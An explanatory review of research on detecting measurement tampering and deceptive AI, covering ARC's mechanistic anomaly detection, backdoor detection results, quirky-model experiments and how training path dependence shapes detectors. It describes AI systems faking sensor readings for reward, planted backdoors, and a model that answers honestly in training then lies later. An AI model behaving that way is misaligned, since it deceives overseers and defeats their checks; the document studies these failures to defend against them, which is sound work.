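Christiano says that ARC does not yet have an adequate notion of explanation. Proof is too strict a standard, since nobody expects to prove from the weights of a complex physical simulation that diamonds usually stay where they are. ARC hopes to formalise *heuristic arguments*. These treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, and new considerations can overturn them. Another candidate is causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research that tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations that should not matter if the hypothesis is right.

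A real explanation of the predictor's predictions would probably contain many separate reasons, and tampering could be one of them. Even if no trusted case involves tampering, the predictor may give it a small probability on trusted inputs, so a complete explanation would include tampering.

Christiano's proposal is to choose a number ε that is larger than the share of good readings that tampering and other bad reasons could explain on the trusted set. A set of reasons *S* is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the good readings there. For a hard case *x*, the detector computes:

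coverage(*x*) = the smallest share of the good readings in *x* that any plausibly good *S* explains

The detector flags cases with low coverage. Suppose ε is 0.1% and the diamond looks safe in trusted cases because a door holds (60%), a guard intervenes (39.9%), fog delays the robber (0.06%) or someone has tampered with the camera (0.04%). Every plausibly good set must include the door and the guard, so cases that depend on them pass. But a set can omit tampering and still explain 99.96% of the good readings, so the detector flags tampering.

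The detector also flags the fog, which is a good reason but rare enough to omit. In Christiano's more extreme example, ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important factors keep the diamond in view, so the detector can omit any one of them and flag an ordinary case. He suggests making ε smaller or asking the AI for plans that succeed for the usual mixture of reasons. The method also works only if developers choose reasons as they would choose terms from a sum, and cannot include or exclude individual cases at will.

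ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into formalising explanation, finding explanations and checking individual cases against them. It identifies finding explanations as the main technical risk, and Christiano thinks there is a good chance that this step is impossible. He remains optimistic partly because, in the examples where finding an explanation looks hopeless, training on correct labels might also fail to produce an outcome tracker, which would make those examples a problem for other approaches too.

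In a later account of its research, ARC describes an algorithm that reads the weights of a simple type of network and estimates its average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling. This is progress on explaining a network's behaviour from its weights, but a tampering detector also has to identify the reason for a single prediction.

### Clever defences and a second sensor

Christiano considers false alarms about new defences a more serious problem than false alarms about rare reasons. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any trusted case, so it always looks safe because nothing happens to it. If a robber later arrives and the SmartVault stops them with an ingenious defence, the diamond looks safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag a hacked camera.

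He sees no way to fix this with only one sensor. With two, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, a detector can check why the readings agree. Both readings depend on the diamond being safe if no robber comes or the defence works, but not if a robber tampers with both sensors.

The detector would search for explanations that account for each reading separately in the new case and for the agreement between readings in trusted cases. It would then select the one that explains the least agreement in the new case. After a successful defence, any explanation of the readings has to include the step from the defence to the diamond's safety. The trusted cases already require the step from the diamond's safety to the agreement, and the two steps together explain why the readings agree. After tampering, the explanation can attribute each reading to the tampering and leave the agreement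 unexplained, so the detector flags the case.

Whether this works depends on details of explanation that ARC had not settled, so Christiano mostly set it aside. He points out that developers might accept the false alarms if they only want to flag unusual situations for closer supervision. An AI could also still do things that no person understands, as long as the readings look good for the usual reason.

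### One mechanism for both real and fake positives

A replica with the right weight would make the two-sensor test harder. The camera and the plate would agree because one object caused both readings, as in trusted cases. An explanation of this agreement that starts from "something that looks and weighs like a diamond is on the plate" also covers the replica, but one that goes back to how the object got there does not.

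The detector's output therefore depends on how detailed the explanation is and how far back it goes. If the explanation is too detailed, the detector may flag a successful defence because the robber brought an unfamiliar drill, and if it is too coarse, the detector accepts the replica. Both explanations can account for every trusted positive, so the trusted cases do not determine which one to use. The labels left much the same ambiguity between the two trackers.

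The measuring process causes a similar problem because it is part of every trusted explanation. For example, camera software might fill in a briefly blocked view from earlier frames. In trusted cases, it does this whenever a guard walks past. If a robber stands in the same place while taking the diamond, the same mechanism produces good footage. Under Christiano's rule, an explanation cannot omit that mechanism if the mechanism explains more than ε of the good readings on the trusted set.

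The function correctness dataset may be a natural example. A predictor that traces only the lines the tests run would predict good results in the same way for a correct function and a flawed one, so no check of its reasoning would reveal a difference.

Christiano also hopes to detect an AI that answers honestly during training to survive, then lies later. Its answers depend on its beliefs about the world during training and on its strategy afterwards. But a less detailed explanation, that it gives whatever answer serves its aims, covers both cases.

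### Mechanisms that may be too hard to tell apart

Even if fakes always use a different mechanism, recognising the difference might take an impractical amount of computation. Christiano's best example, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, it picks a random smaller number *a* and passes *n* if dividing *a*ⁿ by *n* leaves the remainder *a*. Every prime passes. Most other numbers soon fail when the test is repeated, but a few, known as Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*.

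The smallest composite number that always passes the test is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number with no repeated prime factors always passes if, for each prime factor *p*, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Primes and numbers like 561 therefore pass for different reasons, and we can't tell from the result which reason applies.

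This matters when someone searches for a number using the test as the definition of "prime". If they want a number greater than 3 that is divisible by 3 and always passes the test, they can find only Carmichael numbers, because no prime greater than 3 is divisible by 3. Similarly, a planner that searches for good readings when real success is difficult may find only plans that involve tampering.

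One better test for primes, the Rabin–Miller test, looks for numbers whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, the number being tested. If *n* is prime, the only such numbers below *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. For 561, 67 is another, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. But Christiano notes that people had the Fermat test for many years before they found a reliable fast alternative in the 1970s, and he knows of no automatic way to get from one to the other. Training might likewise produce a model that predicts good readings without giving anyone an efficient way to learn why the readings are good.

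He knows of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart. That is only weak evidence that none exist, because "distinct mechanism" has no precise definition and the claim would have to hold for every kind of computation. He guesses there is roughly a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

If this assumption is false, the problem extends well beyond anomaly detection. When there is no efficient way to recognise tampering, training cannot produce an outcome tracker, however heavily a penalty favours one, and inspecting the predictor would not help either. A planner could still use such a predictor to steal the diamond, even if the predictor arguably doesn't know whether the diamond is safe.

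Christiano suggests three alternatives for that situation. Developers could make fooling the sensors harder than doing the task. They could make the sensors impossible to fool by accident, then check whether the system that proposes plans is trying to fool them. Or they could define what it means for an AI to know what is going on and verify that their AI knows it.

### Planted mechanisms that resist inspection

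There are some precise results for *backdoors*, which are changes to a model that make it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function and receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger. They must change the function's output on the trigger while changing it on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair they received.

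The trigger has to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could easily make the altered function undetectable. The defender also has the advantage of seeing a suspicious input. Earlier work by other researchers had shown that backdoors can be undetectable when the defender has to judge a model without such an input.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is:

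max( 1/2, 1 − *c* · VC · ε )

Here *c* is a factor that stays within fixed bounds, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the permitted functions can label in every possible way. If VC is 1,000 and the attacker can change one input in a million, the defender's chance of losing is roughly 0.1%, up to the factor *c*. The defender wins by repeatedly learning a new function from samples of the one they received, then taking a majority vote of the new functions on the suspicious input. Relearning tends to remove a change that affects so few inputs.

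The result changes when the defender has limited computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn functions of the permitted kind, an efficient defence exists. But for general circuits of reasonable size, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that an attacker can hide the change so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than random guessing, even with access to the complete circuit.

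Defence can be faster than learning for decision trees, which apply yes-or-no tests to an input until they reach a leaf containing the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a change that affects very few of them must involve a leaf that takes many tests to reach. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a thousand reaches a leaf after 20 or more tests, so a defender can flag any input that does. This is a small working example of mechanistic anomaly detection, because the defender looks at how the function produced its output.

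The general result rules out an efficient detector that works for every circuit. It does not show that ordinary training hides tampering this way, since ordinary training involves no attacker with cryptographic tools. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the analogy limits what the theorems reveal about AI systems. The game also defines an anomaly exactly, as a difference from the original function, but nobody has a reference version of the SmartVault's predictor.

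### Tests on quirky models

Most experiments lack a definition of explanation, so they instead measure how statistically unusual the model's internal state is. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried this on the "quirky" models described earlier, which answer correctly for Alice and use a faulty rule for Bob. According to the group's *MAD research update*, a simple anomaly score had averaged an AUROC of 0.95 in the original work by Mallen and colleagues, but a detector could succeed there just by picking up on the name.

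The researchers made the task harder by using 16 names for each kind of behaviour. They trained detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. One detector used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a case's activations lie from the trusted average relative to the normal variation in each direction. With Mistral 7B, it had an average AUROC of 0.87, while another method, which could analyse all the test cases together, reached 0.94.

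Activation-based detectors were nearly perfect on many tasks but unreliable on film-review sentiment and science questions, a difference that the averages do not show. Familiarity is also hard to judge. In plots of the activations for questions about city populations, one direction separated Alice's cases from Bob's and another separated easy questions from hard ones, so hard but normal cases also lay some distance from the trusted data.

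The detectors responded to Bob's way of answering even when it gave the right answer. The best one had an AUROC of 0.93 where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.96 where they disagreed. Flagging Bob's correct answers is a success by the method's standard, but a developer who only wants to know whether the answer is right would count those flags as false alarms.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared anomaly detectors on Mistral and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors gave excellent results on arithmetic with both models. On city populations, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.99 with Mistral but only 0.58 with Llama. Llama hadn't properly learned to answer differently for Bob on some other tasks, so the detectors had little to find there, but it had learned to do so on city populations. Detection worked well only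 when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far enough apart. A model can evidently behave in two different ways without a separation that these methods can detect.

EleutherAI researchers tried a more mechanistic measurement, attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if parts of the model's activity were replaced with their average. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no such method consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the Mahalanobis distance either. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results discouraging and says the group is giving the work lower priority.

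These tests do not refute Christiano's proposal, because none of the detectors had the kind of explanation he wants. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that current methods for splitting up a network can identify active features but not active mechanisms, which depend on the network's parameters.

### Tests on planted backdoors

A recent method examines the parameters more directly. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on each case rises and falls. If two cases depend on the same mechanism, their losses should move together. The basic score is:

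*s*(*x*) = average, over trusted cases *i*, of the correlation between loss(*i*) and loss(*x*)

The loss on a new case measures how well the altered model still reproduces the original model's answer, so the method doesn't need a correct label. Suppose three changes to the weights give losses of 1, 3 and 2 on a trusted case. If the same changes give losses of 2, 6 and 4 on a new case, the two sets of losses have a correlation of 1. If they give 2, 2 and 5 instead, the correlation is 0 and the new case looks anomalous.

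Keenan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. They rated each defence by how far it reduces successful attacks and how much it lowers accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 means the defence changes nothing and a perfect defence scores close to 1. Their best method for judging cases one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training data, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the highest rating, which a developer without labelled attacks could not do.

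They also planted backdoors in language models. In one test, a 2-billion-parameter model gave a fixed hostile reply if a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, and the best activation-based detector had 0.76. In another test, they trained a model to make its activations for normal and triggered prompts hard to separate. The new method still had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best alternative.

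The image tests resemble tampering more closely than the language tests do. An image classifier can output "airplane" because it recognises a plane or because it detects the trigger, much as a predictor can expect good readings because the outcome is good or because the readings are faked. In the language tests, the hostile reply was unlike any normal answer, so a detector did not have to distinguish between two reasons for the same output.

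Keenan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it should rely mainly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting ordinary cases. This is plausible for a planted backdoor, but less so for what a predictor has learned about cameras, which it also needs in ordinary cases. If the same weights predict both honest footage and a false picture, the losses on the two may rise and fall together.

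The method also needs trusted cases in which people can confirm the mechanism as well as the answer. In the researchers' tests, its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger. They suggest setting the cut-off so that the detector flags, for example, 5% of trusted cases. The false-alarm rate could still exceed 5% on hard cases, where real successes may come from new mechanisms.

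In a 2022 post, ARC proposes tests that use naturally occurring differences in the reasons for a model's output. For example, a language model may write that a character answers a question wrongly because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, or because it predicts that the character would lack it. A detector would be given many examples of one reason and have to recognise the other. Nobody plants the second mechanism, and the two could use the same weights.

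## The assumption that training reaches the outcome tracker

Developers need training to reach the outcome tracker. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from one setting of the weights and makes many small changes that reduce the error, stopping when the error is low enough. It does not compare all the detectors that fit the labels, so the detector it reaches can depend on where it started and what it learned on the way. Researchers call this *path dependence*.

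Path dependence is different from a preference for simplicity. Even if the outcome tracker has the shortest description given the predictor, training may reach a longer rule first. Once that rule fits the labels, little training signal remains to move the weights towards another one.

### Why a head start matters

Suppose a detector reads an outcome feature and a belief feature from the predictor, each of which is 1 for "safe" and −1 for "gone". The detector multiplies each feature by two weights in a row, as a network with one hidden layer might, and adds the results. If *u* is the product of the two weights for the outcome, and *v* the product for the belief, then:

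*s*(*x*) = *u* · outcome + *v* · belief

In trusted cases both features equal the label, so every detector with *u* + *v* = 1 has zero error. Suppose the two weights behind each product start equal and positive. Each step of gradient descent on the squared error then changes all four weights by the same percentage, so the ratio of *u* to *v* stays constant. If *u* starts at 0.0009 and *v* at 0.0001, they end at 0.9 and 0.1. A fake positive, with outcome −1 and belief 1, then scores −0.8, and the detector rejects it. If the starting values are swapped, the fake scores 0.8 and the detector accepts it.

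Neither feature is simpler, and both detectors fit the labels perfectly. The extra layer matters because with a single weight per feature, each step would add the same amount to both weights. Both would end near 0.5, and the fake would score about zero.

When training stops can matter as well. Suppose the belief feature is larger, at 2 and −2. If the steps are small, the belief part of the score quadruples whenever the outcome part doubles. Here is one such run:

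| Stage | Outcome part | Belief part | Score of a real positive | Score of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 | −0.008 |
| Early | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.028 | −0.012 |
| Later | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| End | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |

With a cut-off at zero, the detector classifies every trusted case correctly throughout training. Its training error keeps falling only because the target score is 1. The detector rejects the fake if the developer stops training early, but accepts it if training runs to the end. With other starting values, stopping early could do harm instead.

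### Which features start ahead

Some features are also easier for real networks to use from the start. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which two of the three properties predicted the label perfectly. They tested how well a linear classifier could read each property from the network's activations. One of the two predictive properties always became much easier to read than the other. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as before training.

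The losing property predicted every label, yet it sometimes became harder to read than in the untrained network. A developer who fine-tunes a whole predictor might therefore weaken an outcome feature that the predictor already had. Training only a probe avoids this risk because it leaves the predictor unchanged.

A network can favour a feature with a head start over one that fits the labels better. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network 32 binary inputs. Half carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could compute, and the other half carried a harder one that no linear layer could. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time and the harder one 90%, the network still favoured the easy one.

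Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this kind of advantage *availability* and distinguish it from *predictivity*, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. They made one of two features more available by scaling it up in the input. This feature was right 85% of the time and the other 90%, but at 64 times the scale of the other, it had more influence than their relative predictivity justified. The bias was stronger in deeper networks.

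Linear models showed little of the bias in these experiments, but a linear probe trained on trusted cases still depends on the salience of each feature. The two features in the experiments sometimes disagreed, so the training data contained evidence about how much weight each deserved. Trusted cases contain no such evidence about the two trackers.

Networks usually learn simple features first, so these experiments don't show whether such features have an advantage because they are simple or because they are learned first. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, separated these explanations by changing the order of training. Their network had to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned both perfectly, but the easy feature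 still accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer.

Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can represent a hard feature in several ways, for example through intermediate results, so the researchers also counted every pattern in the four relevant inputs. By this measure, the gap disappeared when the hard feature came first but remained large when the network learned both features at once. The order in which the network learns the features therefore has its own effect on the gap, in addition to the effect of their complexity.

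Networks that learned the features in different orders behaved alike but had differently organised activations. Similarly, two predictors could predict equally well while a probe finds the outcome in one and people's beliefs in the other, because they learned different features first. Lampinen and colleagues saw related effects in vision and language tasks, but the architecture, optimiser and task could shift or even reverse them, so training order alone is not enough to predict which feature will dominate.

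A feature that is more prominent than another early in training can also lose that lead later. *Shape or Texture* (2021) estimated how many dimensions of an image classifier encoded shape and how many encoded texture at 18 points in its training. Texture was prominent early and declined later, while shape increased. Shape increased only slightly with training on ordinary photographs, but much faster with training on images whose textures had been artificially altered, where texture predicted the label poorly. If that poor prediction caused the change, a belief tracker that takes an early lead on a trusted set may keep it, because no trusted label conflicts with it.

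### Repeated runs with the same test score

Experiments from 2019 and 2020, on models now old and small, showed how much generalisation can depend on chance. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. The paper then tested the models on sentences that defeat shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

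D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) ran similar tests on a wider range of systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. The table gives ranges for the language models and averages for the image classifiers, with standard deviations across runs.

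| Model and study | Runs | Result on the usual test | Result on a test of a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence implication (McCoy and colleagues) | 100 | 83.6–84.8% correct | 0–66% correct when subject and object swap places |
| ResNet-50, photographs (D'Amour and colleagues) | 50 | 75.9% correct, deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% correct on pixelated images, deviation 2.4 points |
| Big Transfer, photographs (D'Amour and colleagues) | 30 | 86.2% correct, deviation 0.1 points | 46.2% correct on images with altered contrast, deviation 1.9 points |
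| BERT, sentence similarity (D'Amour and colleagues) | 100 | Correlation of 0.87–0.90 with human ratings | Correlation of 0.3–0.7 between the model's gender associations and real employment figures |

D'Amour and colleagues produced the runs in the last row by fine-tuning five separately pretrained copies of BERT 20 times each. On a related pronoun task, models fine-tuned from the same copy tended to have similar gender associations. The effects of chance events in pretraining can evidently survive fine-tuning, so the random starting weights of a detector's predictor may bias the detector.

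Some variation between runs is only noise from having a limited number of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation in true performance was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller model, but this much noise can't explain a range from 0 to 66%.

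*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues that grouped the 100 models by *basin*, a region of weight settings with low training error, separated from other such regions by settings with higher error. The two resulting groups were almost the same as the models that relied on the word-overlap shortcut and the models that avoided it. Further training on the same data, in small steps, would therefore be unlikely to turn one kind of model into the other.

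Agreement between runs is not evidence that training has found the right rule. None of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models was right more than 4% of the time on passive sentences such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", which does not imply that the student stopped the doctor. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The runs shared their data and pretrained weights, and almost all of them made the same mistake.

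D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data rewards the wrong rule. If a labeller keeps falling for the same trick, the data rewards the wrong rule, and every run should learn the same mistake. With perfect trusted labels, the choice between the outcome tracker and the belief tracker is underspecified. Different runs might return different detectors, or their shared starting point might lead them all to the belief tracker.

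### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Some researchers have tested directly whether language models generalise from easy cases to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models either easy or hard worked examples and then asked them hard questions. They measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones could provide:

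share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

The share recovered is the gain in accuracy on hard questions from easy examples, divided by the gain from hard examples, with both gains measured against accuracy with no examples. If a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 68% with easy ones and 70% with hard ones, the share recovered is 18/20, or 90%.

The main tests used a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters and at most ten examples in the prompt. The questions covered school science, college science and mathematics, arithmetic word problems, and trivia that required combining several facts. Hase and colleagues tried six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. The easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights gave similar results on everything except the word problems.

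The share fell when the gap in difficulty was large. On college questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% and examples from third-grade science 57%. Easy examples can also be the better choice when hard ones have less reliable labels. In one test, easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions when 10% of their labels and 20% of the hard examples' labels were wrong.

These results support training on a small, clean trusted set, but they do not help distinguish between the two trackers. Experts know the answers to even the hard questions, so a detector that tracked what a well-informed person would say would do as well as one that tracked the truth. The results are evidence against a detector that tracks only what a third-grader would say, but a model trained on adult writing was unlikely to learn that rule anyway.

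Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during pretraining.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 pairs of training and test data to study reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. In some pairs, the test task was simply very different from the training task or more difficult. A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned to judge answers to Python programming tasks, judged 84% of US history questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Another, trained on easy pattern puzzles, judged 75% of much harder ones correctly. Like the questions in Hase and colleagues' tests, these do not cover cases where belief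 and outcome differ.

Other pairs were designed to separate following an instruction from resembling a person. One prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids an answer in capital letters, but adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary examples often failed when a prompt offered money or a free personal trainer for a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models favour responses that fit the kinds of people found in internet text. The models typically preferred the response to which a language model would assign a higher probability, and this preference also partly explains their success on the very different tasks.

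The researchers collected the 15 most challenging pairs into a benchmark. Several techniques that use a model's internal representations did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but even these scored close to chance or worse on six of the 15. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* describes this as weak evidence that no technique will generalise reliably without exploiting some more specific structure. The benchmark does not test techniques that compare many unlabelled hard cases, such as probing for evidence of tampering, because its rules let a technique see only one test example at a time.

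These designed pairs resemble the tampering problem more closely than tests of difficulty do. In ordinary training examples, the response that follows the instruction is often also what an agreeable person would write, so both rules fit the examples. The pairs differ from the tampering problem because people can easily tell which test answer is right, whereas a belief tracker fails on cases that fool people. The models' mistakes show that human text can make an unintended rule easier to learn, though that rule need not be "report what the evaluator would believe".

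Canavan and colleagues, whose maths prompts included a professor's opinion, argue that earlier evaluations of easy-to-hard training may have been too optimistic because the datasets often contained nothing more salient to the model than the truth. This criticism applies to the exam questions that Hase and colleagues used. Good results on such questions may depend on the absence of a competing belief, but hard tampering cases are dangerous because a competing belief is present.

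### What the predictor makes easiest to reach

Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by leading it to use a representation of truth that does not depend on difficulty. Clymer and colleagues cite several earlier findings that fine-tuning teaches language models few new concepts. If so, training a detector mostly selects a concept that the predictor already contains. An optimist can then hope that very little training will be enough, because the predictor must track the diamond's location to predict much else.

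A pessimist can argue from the same account that if training changes little, the result depends heavily on which suitable concept was nearest at the start. If someone fine-tunes a copy of the predictor, the nearest concept may be the measurement tracker, because the predictor already outputs the probability that all measurements look good, which is also the right answer in trusted cases.

Suppose the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 in every trusted case. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output has a size of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a new output that starts at a probability of 0.5, which is fifty times larger. Fine-tuning would therefore barely change the predictor's existing rule. Replacing the output layer removes that rule's immediate advantage, but the layers below still compute whatever helps predict measurements.

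Training from scratch avoids this head start, which may be why it beat probing on Roger and colleagues' stories about an auditor. But a network trained only on a few thousand trusted programs is unlikely to learn enough Python to follow the hard programs, and the point of using a predictor is that it has learned from those too.

Human text may instead give the belief tracker the head start, if it makes people's opinions more salient than the truth. Training on human approval could add to this. Canavan and colleagues cite a finding that such training can make language models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Mistaken approval and equal fit are different causes, but they can combine. If a developer later trained that model on perfect trusted labels, the model would start with whatever it had learned from the imperfect ones, and the trusted labels would not penalise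 what it had learned.

Developers might try to exploit path dependence by training on trusted cases first. A commenter on the weak-to-strong post made a similar argument about the AI system that chooses actions. If early training rewards only the desired behaviour, the system should settle in the basin for that behaviour and not later jump to a distant one where it tampers with its reward. If it does jump, the commenter wrote, the developers have made a wrong assumption and should shut the system down rather than adjust it.

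The results with BERT weaken this argument, because all 100 models began with the same pretrained weights and saw the same data, yet ended up in different basins. Training on cases where both rules earn full reward does not ensure that a model starts out in the right basin.

The reply in the same discussion also argued that reinforcement learning has to explore widely to find creative strategies that people would not think of, so it will probably come across tampering too. It added that early training can help only if its effects carry over very far, since the system may not be very capable at that stage and must keep the desired behaviour through a great deal of later training. A detector trained early faces a similar difficulty if the predictor later develops a new way of making predictions, as in the counterexample from the prize contest.

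## How such an assumption can be tested or hedged without hard labels

Developers who rely on an assumption about tampering, simplicity, the predictor's internals or the course of training need some way to check it. They cannot score a detector on their own hard cases, which have no labels, but they can score it on a laboratory task with known answers. They can also run several detectors instead of choosing one, and treat disagreement as a warning.

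### Withholding labels that somebody has

In the standard test, researchers choose a task whose answers they know and divide it into easy and hard cases. They train a detector without the labels for the hard cases, then use those labels to score it. Roger and colleagues did this with the diamond programs. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* calls such tests "sandwiching experiments".

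The outcome tracker and the measurement tracker fit the trusted labels equally well, so if a detector separates real from fake positives, the unlabelled data, the predictor or the training method must have favoured the outcome tracker. A good score does not identify the cause. On the diamond programs, the cause may have been the traces that tampering leaves, or only regularities in the templates.

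Because the researchers know the hard answers, a detector that tracked their beliefs would also get a perfect score. The test can only rule out detectors that track the beliefs of someone who knows less than the researchers. In a real vault, the developers don't know enough to label the hard cases, so a detector that tracked their beliefs could get those cases wrong.

Hard labels can also influence a detector that never trains on them, if researchers use them to choose settings such as the learning rate, the penalty weight and when to stop training. Suppose 20 combinations of these settings give AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.9, with an average of 0.7. Researchers who publish only the best result will report 0.9, but a developer without hard labels cannot tell which combination is best and should expect about 0.7.

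In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out that existing methods for handling unfamiliar data use labelled target cases to choose their settings. Daniels and colleagues avoided this in their tampering experiments by choosing settings based on the loss on held-out trusted labels and unlabelled hard cases. But when they proposed a way to estimate how often two classifiers should disagree, they chose its threshold knowing the true rate and the test results.

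### From the test task to the real one

A developer who adopts a method because it passed such tests must infer that it will also work on cases nobody can label. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) write in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that this means assuming, usually without saying so, that whatever made the method work in past experiments will be present in future ones. They add that philosophers have argued for centuries about when to trust a method just because it has always worked.

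Some researchers are quick to generalise from success in one setting. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that ACE, which Daniels and colleagues later applied to tampering, succeeded in a single game environment. It calls this "a good start" and suggests that ACE could scale to a full solution to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a wrong goal that fitted its training.

Testing a method on more tasks puts a tighter limit on how often it is likely to fail. If developers test it on a random sample of ten tasks they care about and it works on all of them, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 26% of such tasks. If it works on all of a hundred, the figure is 3%. But the sample can't include tasks without known answers, so the calculation doesn't cover them.

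The tasks should therefore differ in whatever the assumption depends on. Results from ten datasets in which failed tampering leaves conflicting readings are little evidence of how a detector would perform on a vault where one trick controls every reading. The tampering should also resemble what a trained system would do. Roger and colleagues made their tampering by hand, but a system that learned to tamper for reward might also have learned to leave no traces.

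The results of tampering techniques would also be stronger evidence if, before scoring anything, researchers named the datasets on which they expected each technique to fail. The post on weak-to-strong generalisation says it has no precise definition of the structure these techniques need, so researchers could otherwise explain any failure afterwards by saying that the dataset lacked it.

Knowing why a method works is probably more useful than seeing it pass another test. Suppose researchers show that a probe succeeds because the predictor computes once whether the diamond is there and uses the result to predict every reading. Developers can then look for that computation in their own predictor, which they can inspect even when they can't label its hard cases. They would still have to show that the predictor uses the same computation on hard inputs.

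### Estimating errors from unlabelled cases

Developers have plenty of unlabelled hard cases, but *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan et al., 2022) proves that estimating a detector's accuracy on them is no easier than finding the right labels. Developers can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the hard cases only if the labelled data, the unlabelled hard cases and their own assumptions together determine the probability of each label for each hard case.

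Two common assumptions are covariate shift, where each input keeps its label probabilities, and label shift, where the proportions of the labels change but the cases with each label look the same as before. The same unlabelled data can be compatible with both assumptions, even though they imply different error rates for the same classifier. Assuming covariate shift makes it possible to estimate the error rate when every kind of target case also occurs in the source data, but in the tampering problem the hard cases may have no trusted counterparts.

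Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate error on the target cases. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the known source error rate. The share of target cases below the same threshold is then the estimated target error. On their benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

This method would overestimate the accuracy of a belief tracker. Suppose the tracker is right about 98% of trusted cases, so 2% of them fall below the threshold. Because it is just as confident about hard cases as about easy ones, 2% of the hard positives also fall below the threshold, and the method estimates its accuracy at 98%. If a fifth of the hard positives are fake and the tracker accepts nearly all of them, its true accuracy is about 80%.

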